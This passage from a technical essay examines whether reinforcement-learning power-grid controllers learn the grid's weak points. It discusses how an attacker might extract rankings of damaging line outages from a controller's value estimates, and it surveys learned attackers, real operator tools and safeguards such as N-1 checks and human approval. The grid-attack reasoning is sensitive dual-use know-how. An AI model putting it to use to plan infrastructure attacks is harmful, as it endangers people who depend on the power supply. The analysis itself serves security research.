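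The controller in the example will choose a as long as its estimates for b and c stay below 100. If it estimates b at 10 and c at 90, it still chooses a, as it would with the correct values, but it ranks b and c in the wrong order. Q-learning corrects such errors only when the controller tries b and c, which it does less and less as it improves. Most agents cause many blackouts early in training, so they have some experience of bad actions. But in much of that experience they also chose badly afterwards, so it is a poor guide to what those actions are worth when followed by good choices.

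*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) studied a similar problem outside power grids. MuZero is a successor to AlphaZero that plans with a learned model instead of the real rules. The researchers trained 30 agents on each of two control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. The learned model predicted rewards less accurately the more a policy differed from the one that collected the training data, and a policy that tries to lose differs from it about as much as possible.

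MuZero nevertheless performed well, partly because its search favours actions its policy network rates highly, and its model is more accurate for those actions. An agent's success is therefore weak evidence that its estimates for bad actions are right.

The design of grid agents makes this problem worse. Huawei's agent had a list of 208 switching actions out of 66,810, so its network had no output for more than 99% of the possible actions. Many agents also had high activation thresholds, so they hardly ever acted on a calm grid. Even an agent's estimates of state value have gaps. The opponent at NeurIPS 2020 cut only ten of the 59 lines, so estimates for the sudden loss of any other line would rest mostly on extrapolation.

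Some of the best agents never learned action values. Baidu's evolved network, for example, only had to produce a good shortlist of actions, so the result was the same whether an omitted action was slightly worse or disastrous.

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO fall somewhere in between. In the simplest case, the network gives each action a score, which it converts into a probability. An average update then changes the score in proportion to

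π(a|s) × [Q(s, a) − V(s)]

At the start of training, when a, b and c are equally likely, V is about 67. The formula gives −2.2 for b and −8.9 for c, so training lowers c's probability more than b's, and the network learns something about which is worse. Once the policy chooses a 98% of the time and b and c 1% each, the values are only −0.39 for b and −0.59 for c, and they keep shrinking as b and c become rarer. The final order of b and c may depend as much on chance and the starting weights as on how good each action is.

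PPO also trains a critic, a second network (or a second output of the same one) that estimates state values. The argument about ranking line losses therefore still applies to PPO, within the range of states the critic has seen.

### The worst mistake and the best attack

Even perfectly accurate action values may not be enough for an attacker to work out what to do, because they are calculated as if good actions will follow, and an attacker may intend to follow one harmful action with another.

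| Action | Further steps under good play | Further steps under hostile play |
|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | 30 |
| b | 60 | 2 |
| c | 40 | 10 |

The controller's values rank c as the worst action, but b is better for the attacker. Action b might split a substation in a way that leaves a whole region dependent on one line. A good controller can keep the grid running in that state for some time, but an attacker can cut the line at the next step. Action c might cause an overload that a good controller can only partly repair, but it would give the attacker fewer ways to do further damage.

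The difference comes from the recursive formulas. As before, the controller's values satisfy

Q\*(s, a) = E[ r(s, a) + γ × maxₐ′ Q\*(s′, a′) ]

With the same reward for each step the grid survives, the values under hostile play satisfy

Q⁻(s, a) = E[ r(s, a) + γ × minₐ′ Q⁻(s′, a′) ]

The controller chooses the action with the highest Q\*, and the attacker chooses the one with the lowest Q⁻. Q⁻ uses the minimum instead of the maximum at every future step, so sorting Q\* in reverse does not give Q⁻. In the example, the controller's values would help an attacker only a little. An attacker who relied on them would choose c, and the grid would last 10 steps, compared with an average of 14 after a random first choice and 2 after the attacker's best choice.

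*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) describes a way to train agents using a formula of the second type. The formula takes the minimum over the actions an attacker could cause, and a separate network, the worst-attack critic, learns the resulting values. Once those actions are known, the update is easy to compute. This suggests that values under attack need not be hard to learn, but that an ordinary critic does not provide them.

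The distinction matters less if the controller stays in charge after the attack, as it did in the experiments of Pan and colleagues. An attacker that can make only one cut does best by minimising Vπ(s without i), where π is the controller's policy, and the controller's critic is trained to estimate this value. In most of their runs against trained controllers, one cut by the learned attacker was enough to cause a blackout, so a reliable critic could have helped an attacker in those tests. With several cuts, the attacker again has to account for later cuts when choosing each one, and the controller's values become less suitable.

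### What do the theorems require?

Richens and Everitt show how an agent's choices can reveal what it has learned. Suppose an agent must choose between two arrangements of a grid. The safe one always earns 6. The risky one earns 10 if a certain line holds and nothing if the line fails. In a heatwave, the line fails with an unknown probability p. Someone tells the agent that there will be a heatwave with probability q, and that otherwise the line is certain to hold. The best choice is the risky arrangement as long as

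10 × (1 − q × p) > 6

If the agent switches to the safe arrangement when q passes 0.8, then p must be 0.5. An observer who knows the rewards can reconstruct the causal model from the agent's choices by repeating this with many kinds of change. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible reward, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

In this example, the agent's choice doesn't affect whether the line fails. The 2024 theorems apply only to decisions like this, in which the agent does not influence its reward by changing the environment. A grid controller does influence its reward this way, because its switching changes the flows. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, including those that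 make a series of decisions.

That removes one obstacle, but others remain. In an earlier paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), Ceriscioli and Mohan present an algorithm that assumes the agent's policy is optimal under every change considered. It also does not recover the behaviour of variables that the agent's decision affects directly. On a grid, those variables would include the line flows, which matter most to an attacker.

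The larger difficulty is that these theorems assume an agent that is robust to changes in any variable in its environment, alone or in combination. Competition agents trained on only a few mixes of generation and, in some editions, cuts to a fixed list of lines. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still have learned part of the model, but the part an attacker needs is likely to be missing. If a line cut defeats an agent when a better response would have saved the grid, the agent was not robust to that cut, so the theorem does not imply that it had learned that part of the model. If no response would have saved the grid, all were equally bad, and the agent's choice among them is no evidence of what it had learned.

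The KAIST agent coped worse with attacks than a weaker rival, and Pan and colleagues concluded that ordinary training does not automatically make an agent robust. If running a grid well does not guarantee robustness, it also does not guarantee the knowledge that robustness is supposed to bring.

### From many goals to one

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) start from a different ability, that of pursuing whichever goal the agent is given as input. A goal may be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between two such sequences. Richens and colleagues proved that if the agent does nearly as well as possible on enough of these goals, an observer can recover the environment's transition probabilities from its policy.

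The method relies on either-or questions. For example, an observer might ask an agent to make a line disconnect either at most k times in ten attempts or more than k times, and see which option it pursues. If the agent goes for "more than k" when k is 2 but "at most k" when k is 3, the line disconnects in roughly three attempts out of ten. For a transition with true probability P, the error in the estimate P̂ is at most

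|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

where δ is the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent. With n = 50 and δ = 0.1, the observer can place a probability of 0.3 to within about 0.10. For a probability of 0.01, the error could be as large as 0.02, or twice the probability itself, so even a capable agent may have learned little about rare outcomes.

The theorem therefore supports the claim that learning to keep a grid running entails learning how to make it fail only for an agent that has already learned to make it fail. To learn from the either-or questions how an action leads to a failure, the observer has to ask about that failure, and the agent has to be good at causing it on request.

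A competition agent has one goal and would need retraining to pursue another. The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, but a game over ends the scenario permanently. Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* allows the environment to restart, as Grid2Op does with each new scenario, but its result still requires an agent that is optimal for a rich class of goals.

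These conditions may be stricter than necessary. Richens and colleagues tested their method in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. But they also proved that an agent that is optimal only for goals concerning the next step need not have learned anything about the transition probabilities, and the greedy grid agent is close to this case.

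For agents with a single goal, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much a policy reveals. They assume that at first every possible environment is equally likely. Learning which policy is optimal for one reward then provides exactly

n × log₂ m bits

of information about the environment, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, that comes to about 46 bits. A full description of the same environment requires 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy leaves nearly all of it open.

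The formula gives just enough information to identify one action in each state. Identifying the best of a, b and c takes 1.58 bits, while ranking all three takes 2.58. The 14-substation grid has 203 distinct actions, so if nothing else distinguished them, knowing the best action would still leave 202 candidates for the worst.

On a real or simulated grid, someone who knows the physics can usually infer which actions do harm from which ones help. In the four-line substation, for example, joining A to D helps for the same reason that joining A to C does harm. The calculation shows that an agent can succeed at one goal without a full model of the environment. But it covers only what an optimal policy reveals, and the network behind a policy may store much more, possibly including a full model.

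The "good regulator theorem", a 1970 result from control theory, does not show that an agent must learn a model of the grid to run it well. It is often said to prove that any good controller of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues point out that it proves something much weaker, which a policy that takes the same action in every state could satisfy. An agent that never acts could therefore count as a model of the grid.

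### Is the knowledge already in the simulator?

Anyone with Grid2Op can remove a line from a test grid and calculate the result. The competition agents relied heavily on this ability, and the tree search of Zetto and colleagues did almost as well without a learned policy as with one. On this view, a trained controller gives an attacker nothing new, because whatever it has learned about failure came from the simulator, and anyone who has the simulator can get more accurate results by running it directly.

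The objection is convincing for single failures on small grids, where there are only a few dozen lines to try. Combinations of failures are harder to check exhaustively. The grid from the 2022 competition has 186 lines, which gives 17,205 pairs and more than a million sets of three. At 10 milliseconds per calculation, checking every set of three would take nearly three hours for a single five-minute step and about eight months for a week of steps. Those calculations would still leave out how the controller responds. A trained network could estimate in milliseconds which combinations are worth checking.

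Learned controllers have also found combinations that people probably would not, such as the sequences from Baidu's agent that Marot and colleagues called superhuman. But those combinations were remedies, and a controller that can find remedies may not be able to find damaging combinations. Nobody appears to have used a trained controller to find a damaging combination that a simple search of the simulator had missed.

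The learned attackers are better evidence that training in a simulator can teach an agent to identify weak points quickly, since they choose a line to attack without trying each one first. But they learned this by practising attacks, so their success doesn't show that learning to control the grid would have taught them the same thing.

The objection also depends on having a model of the grid. For someone with a controller but no simulator, even a rough ranking of line losses inside the controller could be new information.

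### Knowledge, access and power

A network may contain knowledge that nobody can extract, and someone who extracts it may have no way to use it. How easily an outsider could extract it depends on the type of controller.

| Controller | What its training produces | What someone could read off directly |
|---|---|---|
| Q-network | A value for each action on its list | A ranking of those actions, least reliable near the bottom |
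| PPO and other actor-critic agents | Action probabilities and a critic | A ranking of line losses, if the designers kept a critic that values states |
| Evolved network | Probabilities for a shortlist | Which actions it favours |
| Greedy agent | Nothing | Nothing, because the simulator does the work |

An actor-critic agent can usually run without its critic, so its designers may publish only the policy. An outsider could still run the policy on many altered grids and study its responses to look for weak points. But this is worthwhile only if it takes less work than finding the weak points from scratch. If someone has to check every suspected weak point in the simulator, a poor ranking of them may save no time.

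Richens and colleagues caution that extracting a world model from a policy does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. Their theorem shows only that the policy encodes the model, and they make no claim about what the agent knows in any deeper sense. That may not matter to an attacker, since a table of line losses would be useful whether or not the network that supplied it ever used the information.

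Having the power to act on a grid is also separate from knowing its weak points. An agent with authority to operate switches can do damage without that knowledge. In the four-line substation, an arrangement chosen at random would black out the load immediately a quarter of the time. A simulator that can predict thousands of failures cannot open a switch on a real grid. In the experiments on learned attackers, the simulation rules allowed the attackers to cut lines, so the results do not measure how hard it would be to obtain that power.

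A controller may also be unable to act on what it has learned. If its action list contains only useful substation changes, its critic may rank line outages accurately even though none of its actions can cut a line.

### Experiments that would settle more of it

One direct test would compare two attackers, one that starts training from a controller's weights and one that starts from random weights, with the same grid, target and amount of training. Controllers and attackers choose from different actions, so the first attacker would need a new output layer, but it could keep the layers that process the state of the grid.

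The attacker with the controller's weights might learn faster only because the controller had learned useful general features, such as which lines are near one another, rather than where the grid is weak. Another attacker should therefore start from a network trained on a neutral task, such as predicting the next step's line flows. If the attacker with the controller's weights learned faster than both of the others, that would be good evidence that learning to control the grid had taught the network something especially useful for attack. A negative result would be weaker evidence, because the network might hold the information in a form that further training cannot easily use.

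Pan and colleagues did not report such a test. Their attacker scaled the grid's measurements the same way as the KAIST agent, but they describe starting from trained weights only when they retrained the controller. *ROAM* comes closer to a repeated contest. Its protocol trains an attacker against a frozen Q-learning defender, adapts two defenders to that attacker, then trains the attacker again against the updated Q-learning defender. This can show how attack and defence respond to each other, but not whether a defender's weights would give an attacker a head start.

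A simpler test would need no attacker. Researchers could use a trained controller's critic to estimate the grid's value after each possible line loss, then run the controller from each of those states in the simulator. If the critic's ranking matched the actual survival times, the controller would have learned which losses are most dangerous, and that knowledge would be easy to extract. The test should include calm states and lines that were never cut in training. It should also compare the critic with a simple rule, such as ranking lines by their present loading, to show whether the critic adds much. Liu and Tian's network doesn't answer this question because they trained it specifically to predict failures.

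Another approach is to train a small model, called a probe, to predict the worst line loss from the activity inside a controller's network. But a probe can learn the answer for itself, and Richens and colleagues note that with such methods it can be unclear whether the knowledge lies in the agent, the probe or both. Running the same probe on an untrained network that receives the same inputs would show how much the controller's training had contributed.

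The published work on grid agents includes none of these tests, and their results would apply only to the controllers tested. Entailment is a claim about all good controllers, so one that runs a grid well but ranks line losses no better than chance would refute it. If many different controllers ranked the losses accurately, it would be plausible that learning to control a grid usually brings some knowledge of its weak points, which is a weaker claim than entailment.

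Researchers could also vary the number of goals, training one agent only to keep the whole grid running and another to pursue many targets on request, such as holding a chosen line below a chosen loading. If the theorems are a good guide to practice, the second agent should contain a more complete model of the grid, including its failures, even if both agents keep the grid running equally long. The competition agents do not take a goal as an input, so researchers would first have to build one that does.

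## What changes when such agents move from test grids to real control rooms?

No transmission operator appears to let a learned agent operate switches on a live grid without human approval. Control rooms do use software that recommends topology actions, but most of it relies on search and calculation rather than a trained policy. Some automatic controllers already act on their own, but on much narrower tasks than those in the competitions.

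### What operators use today

The broadest survey is *Network Topology Optimisation*, for which NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, interviewed six software vendors and nine transmission operators. It counts 13 operators with live tools for choosing topologies. Most use them to plan hours or days ahead, and support staff run the calculations and advise the control room. A few operators have started trying machine learning.

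One vendor's product may go further and already do some switching without case-by-case approval. NESO credits it with "automated execution" of 95% of topology actions, chosen from robust sets with the help of operator-defined rules, but execution may not include operating the switches. NESO also does not name the product, and rules written by operators are not a learned policy.

TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, has published more detail about its tool. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes how the tool prepares next-day plans for a part of the grid with nine controllable substations.

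1. It calculates the flows for every permitted arrangement at every time step, both with all equipment in service and after each single failure.
2. It keeps the arrangements that stay within limits for the longest stretches.
3. It searches for the cheapest sequence of arrangements through the day, where the cost combines line loadings, open couplers and the amount of switching. Different weights on these costs give different plans.
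4. It groups similar plans and selects 20 to 30 of them.
5. It checks the selected plans with the full alternating-current equations, and an operator chooses among them.

The plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10% to 20% with little switching. But computing new plans every day took too long, and operators had to understand each new plan before they could use it. TenneT therefore began with a fixed shortlist of plans, to be updated perhaps once a month. The tool contains no learned policy, although Artelys, whose agent topped the Paris-region leaderboard in 2023, helped to build it (Artelys, 2024).

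The calculations in the first step also produce a table of which arrangements would overload a line, and after which failure. This information therefore exists for this part of the Dutch grid without any agent having learned it.

TenneT researchers have since found an exact method for planning a whole day of grid arrangements. With 100 possible arrangements, there are 10⁴⁸ ways to choose one for each of 24 hours. But operators want few changes, and with at most three, there are only 2,048 ways to divide the day into blocks of whole hours. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) find the best arrangement for each block and combine the blocks. On real data from a highly congested day, their method found all the best trade-offs between loading and switching effort in under three minutes, not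 counting the time to calculate the flows. An evolutionary search missed some plans that removed all the N-1 overloads with little switching. A learned agent could also miss such plans, and no one could tell from its competition score.

AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project whose partners include RTE and TenneT, brings learned agents closer to the control room. Its assistant, AINETUS, recommends topology changes and redispatching. LF Energy, which hosts open-source software for power grids, lists Grid2Op as the assistant's training environment. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* describes a single display on which operators assess both the grid and the recommendations. AI4REALNET (2026) states that humans remain accountable for decisions. According to the EU's research database CORDIS, the project also studies adjustable autonomy, so the division of work between operator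 and software may change.

Some work aimed at control rooms still uses test grids. A September 2026 conference talk listed by LF Energy (2026) presented reinforcement learning agents trained on SimBench, a public benchmark grid, to choose new connections after a fault.

### Controllers that do not wait for approval

RTE is installing automatic controllers on its 63 and 90 kV lines, where much new wind and solar power connects. According to Parisot (2025), *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)*, each controller covers about ten substations and acts in a closed loop, measuring the results of its actions and adjusting them. RTE (2025) describes using the controllers to curtail generation across a zone. The French energy regulator CRE (2026) noted that installation was accelerating.

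These controllers use model predictive control. A program uses an explicit model of the grid to calculate the best actions over a short period. It carries out the first action, then recalculates from new measurements. Engineers can inspect this model, unlike a reactive agent's weights. The program follows targets set by a higher level of control, and separate protection equipment remains as a last resort.

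The Swiss operator Swissgrid has automated a different task, activating balancing energy, the reserve power that keeps supply equal to demand. Steiner reports in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* that Swissgrid's AI tool now does this without waiting for an operator. It began as a decision-support tool that staff seldom used, and became an autopilot between January and May 2025. Steiner says the tool predicts how much energy the grid will need, but doesn't say whether a learned policy makes the final choice. A mistake could waste money or worsen an imbalance, but the tool cannot split a substation.

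### Switching to save money in US markets

US grid operators also run wholesale markets, so they can put a price on congestion and on the switching that relieves it. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) announced a process for such switching in mid-2023. According to *Transmission Topology Optimization*, a fact sheet from the electricity research institute EPRI, MISO staff or market participants propose a change, MISO studies its cost and safety, and the change goes ahead only if conditions at the time allow.

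MISO saved $113 million in congestion costs in 2025, according to a commissioner's statement published by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2026). Utility Dive reported that it had saved another $95 million in 2026 by mid-August. FERC approved a similar plan at that time from the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), whose grid covers all or part of 17 states. Texas is due to follow early in 2027.

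SPP expects smaller savings. A pilot study estimated them at $18 million to $44 million a year, or 1% to 3% of the roughly $1.6 billion that congestion has recently cost SPP's region each year.

Southwest Power Pool's *Economic Topology Optimization Process* (2025), a version of the procedure from before the federal approval, shows how slowly and cautiously this kind of switching works. SPP would study at most six requests a month and usually keep no more than three changes active at once. In every scenario studied, a change would have to cut production costs by at least $500,000, or by at least 5% and $100,000. It would also have to pass a reliability analysis. The company operating the lines would then make its own assessment and could object on subjective grounds.

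None of these documents describes a learned policy. Idaho National Laboratory's *Transmission Topology Optimization* describes how topology optimisation tools analyse combinations of settings and inform the operator. NewGrid, a software company that worked with SPP on its savings study, pairs an optimiser with a program that tests each proposal against equipment failures. If a proposal fails this test, the program returns new constraints to the optimiser (NewGrid, 2020). Market participants could use a learned agent to find proposals, because SPP tests the proposed change and not the method that produced it.

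### What the test grids leave out

The competition scores compare agents with doing nothing, but people already do some switching on a real grid. *Investigating Network Topology Optimization in the German Transmission Grid* tested an optimiser on real planning data and found that switching could in theory lower its combined cost measure by 50.7%. Existing German practice already achieved about 70% of that reduction. If the measure starts at 100, current practice brings it down to about 65 and the optimiser to about 49, so a new tool could cut today's level by at most about a quarter.

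Real grids can also be much larger than test grids. The largest competition grid had 118 substations, while some commercial tools handle networks with more than 100,000 nodes, and can take between 2 and 15 minutes to do so. These tools save time by using the simplified DC model. According to NESO, the full calculation is 18 times slower on a network the size of Britain's. The simplified model's results are usually within 1% or 2% of the full model's, but errors can reach about 25%, in which case a line shown at 85% of its capacity would actually be at 106%.

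Even an accurate calculation of line loadings leaves out other dangers. Groeneveld and colleagues caution that a plan without N-1 overloads in the DC model may still have problems with voltage, stability or protection equipment. Stability is the grid's ability to settle after a disturbance, and a grid can lose it within seconds, far less time than a single five-minute step. Switching also changes the current that would flow in a short circuit, which must stay within what the equipment can withstand. NESO found no tool that handled thermal, voltage and stability limits together, automatically and at scale. Training in Grid2Op gives an agent little incentive to learn about any limits other than thermal ones.

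The competition opponents cut only lines, but real N-1 rules also cover other failures. TenneT's tool includes the loss of a whole busbar, which can disconnect several lines, generators or loads at once.

Competition agents receive exact measurements and can operate any switch immediately. TenneT's operators cannot move every switch remotely, and Viebahn and colleagues describe day-ahead data as usually flawed, partly because forecasts are uncertain. The grid model can also be wrong, as the local operator's was before the European grid split in January 2021, and an agent trained in such a model cannot learn about the dangers it omits.

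Experienced operators may object to a plan for reasons that no simulator includes. For *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids* (2026), Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues showed proposed topologies to European operators and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" The answers included the need to coordinate with neighbouring grids, limit the number of switching actions and keep voltage angle differences safe. Designers can add such requirements to a simulator or a reward only after somebody has written them down.

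### Is an agent's knowledge tied to one grid?

An ordinary neural network is tied to the grid it was built for, because it receives measurements in a fixed order and has one output for each action. Output 57, for example, might stand for a particular split at a particular substation. On another grid, or after a new line is built, the inputs and outputs no longer match the grid.

A graph neural network avoids this by applying the same calculation at every point of the grid:

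hᵢ′ = f(hᵢ, Σⱼ g(hⱼ, eᵢⱼ))

Here hᵢ is the network's description of element i, the sum runs over the elements connected to it, and eᵢⱼ describes each connection. Training adjusts the functions f and g. These do not depend on the number of elements, so the same network can take a grid of any size as input, though it may not control that grid well.

In *Generalizable Graph Neural Networks for Robust Power Grid Topology Control*, de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025) trained neural networks to imitate good switching decisions and compared two ways of representing the grid as a graph. The usual graph links only elements that are electrically connected, so information does not pass directly between the two busbars of a split substation, even though an agent could rejoin them. The other graph adds different types of links to show these relationships. On familiar power networks, the model using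 the added links did best, followed by an ordinary neural network and then the model using the usual graph. On unfamiliar power networks, both graph models did better than the ordinary one.

An agent that copes better with unfamiliar networks is still far from being able to run another country's grid. NESO lists fragility to network changes and lower accuracy on unseen data as general weaknesses of machine learning in this field. Even a change of simulator lowered the score of Artelys's agent. *Graph Neural Networks for Grid Control* (Holzhueter, Lytaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a German project that is investigating graph neural networks for congestion management and outage planning.

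Knowledge of weak points may transfer even less well than knowledge of remedies. The fatal line on the 118-substation grid is fatal because of the grid around it, so an agent that had memorised its position would have learned nothing about other grids. An agent that had learned to recognise regions with few supply routes might do better. Pan and colleagues moved attackers between controllers on the same grid, but nobody appears to have tried a trained attacker on a different grid.

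### Operators have limited attention

The 2021 competition treated the operator's attention as a resource that agents could use up. Under the alarm rules described earlier, an agent that started with a full supply of attention could raise at most 13 alarms in a week. Each alarm covered a 50-minute window, so all 13 could cover about 11 of the week's 168 hours. Alarms raised at random times would rarely have been valid, yet the winner gave valid warnings before most of its failures. Its fixed rule was evidently useful for predicting when failures would occur, but not where.

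The agents in that competition kept acting unless they failed, and the alarms only signaled when a person should pay attention. With TenneT's tool, nothing happens until an operator chooses a plan. This gives the operator more control but also more to read, so TenneT started with a fixed shortlist.

### What designers can limit

A restriction on a grid controller can affect what it learns, what others can extract from it, or what it can do, but few restrictions affect all three.

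| Restriction | What the controller knows | What others can extract | What it can do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter action list | Less, if applied before training | Less about the removed actions | Fewer kinds of action | Lost remedies |
| Slower switching | Little change | Little change | Fewer actions per hour | Slower repairs |
| N-1 check before each action | No change | No change | Only actions that pass | Calculation time, blocked remedies |
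| Human approval | No change | No change | Only what a person accepts | Delay, operators' attention |
| Restricted weights | No change | Less | No change | Less outside testing |
| Restricted failure records | No change | Less | No change | Less outside research |
| Restricted learned attackers | No change | Less | No change | Less outside testing |

An agent never learns a value for an action that designers remove from its list before training. If they remove the action after training, the agent can no longer take it, but its neural network may still contain the estimated value. In either case, a critic that estimates the value of grid states could also be used to rank the loss of different lines. TenneT's tool permits at most three open couplers and requires at least two lines or transformers on every busbar. The tests on the 14-substation grid suggest that such a filter reduces performance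 only slightly in ordinary conditions, though it may remove arrangements needed in emergencies.

Designers could also divide the list among several agents. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, built with transmission operators, in which separate agents control different substations and generators. Each agent could then do less by itself, though the group might still do as much damage as a single agent with the whole list.

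A cap on the rate of switching gives operators time to notice a fault or an intruder. But it would have prevented Baidu's agent from making the 20 changes that got it through a four-hour line cut. A cap can also make mistakes more harmful. In the four-line substation, the recovery time kept the agent from reversing a bad split. Exempting safe returns to the previous arrangement would avoid some of these problems.

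An N-1 check before each action would reject any arrangement that leaves a whole region dependent on one line. The check doesn't depend on why the agent proposed the arrangement, so it is useful against both errors and misuse. It protects only against the failures on its list and the dangers included in its model of the grid.

An N-1 check that is too strict can block the only remedy. No arrangement of the four-line substation is N-1 secure, so a strict check would reject the good split and let the overload cause a blackout. A more practical rule would compare each action with doing nothing. Hassouna and colleagues' N-1 check slightly improved their agent's results, so safety and performance need not conflict. Testing ten actions against the loss of each of 186 lines takes 1,860 calculations, or about 19 seconds at 10 milliseconds each. That is fast enough for a five-minute step but too slow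 to interrupt a fast cascade.

The three best agents on the robustness track made only 7 to 12 substation changes a week, so a human operator could usually approve each one on a grid of that size. Approval would be harder in emergencies. Baidu's agent averaged a change every 12 minutes during its long sequence, and some changes made sense only as part of a series. A fast cascade leaves no time for approval. Operators can approve responses in advance for emergencies they have studied, as they already do, but not for those they did not foresee.

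An operator's approval protects the grid only if the operator can judge the proposal. An arrangement may look good because it relieves an overload, yet leave the grid vulnerable to a failure that has not happened yet. Showing the results of an N-1 check beside the recommendation would help the operator judge it. *Towards trustworthy artificial intelligence in grid control* (2026) proposes moving from written requirements to offline development and then to supervised operation, with criteria a system must meet before each step.

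Keeping a controller's weights, failure records and trained attackers private does not change how it runs the grid. Privacy matters more for a controller trained on a real grid than for the published competition agents, whose test grids anyone can download. Failure records need protection even if the controller has learned nothing about weak points, because Lehna and colleagues mapped three vulnerable regions from records that came partly from an agent that never acted. But an outsider with a good model of the grid might not need the operator's own controller to train a damaging attacker, since Pan and colleagues' attackers damaged controllers they had never trained against.

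A learned attacker is the most sensitive of the three, since its purpose is to find damaging cuts. But retraining against one made the KAIST agent much harder to defeat, and designers who avoided building attackers would give up that benefit. They could instead train and test the controller against an attacker on an isolated system and release only the improved controller, although its weights might then contain more information about the grid's weak points.
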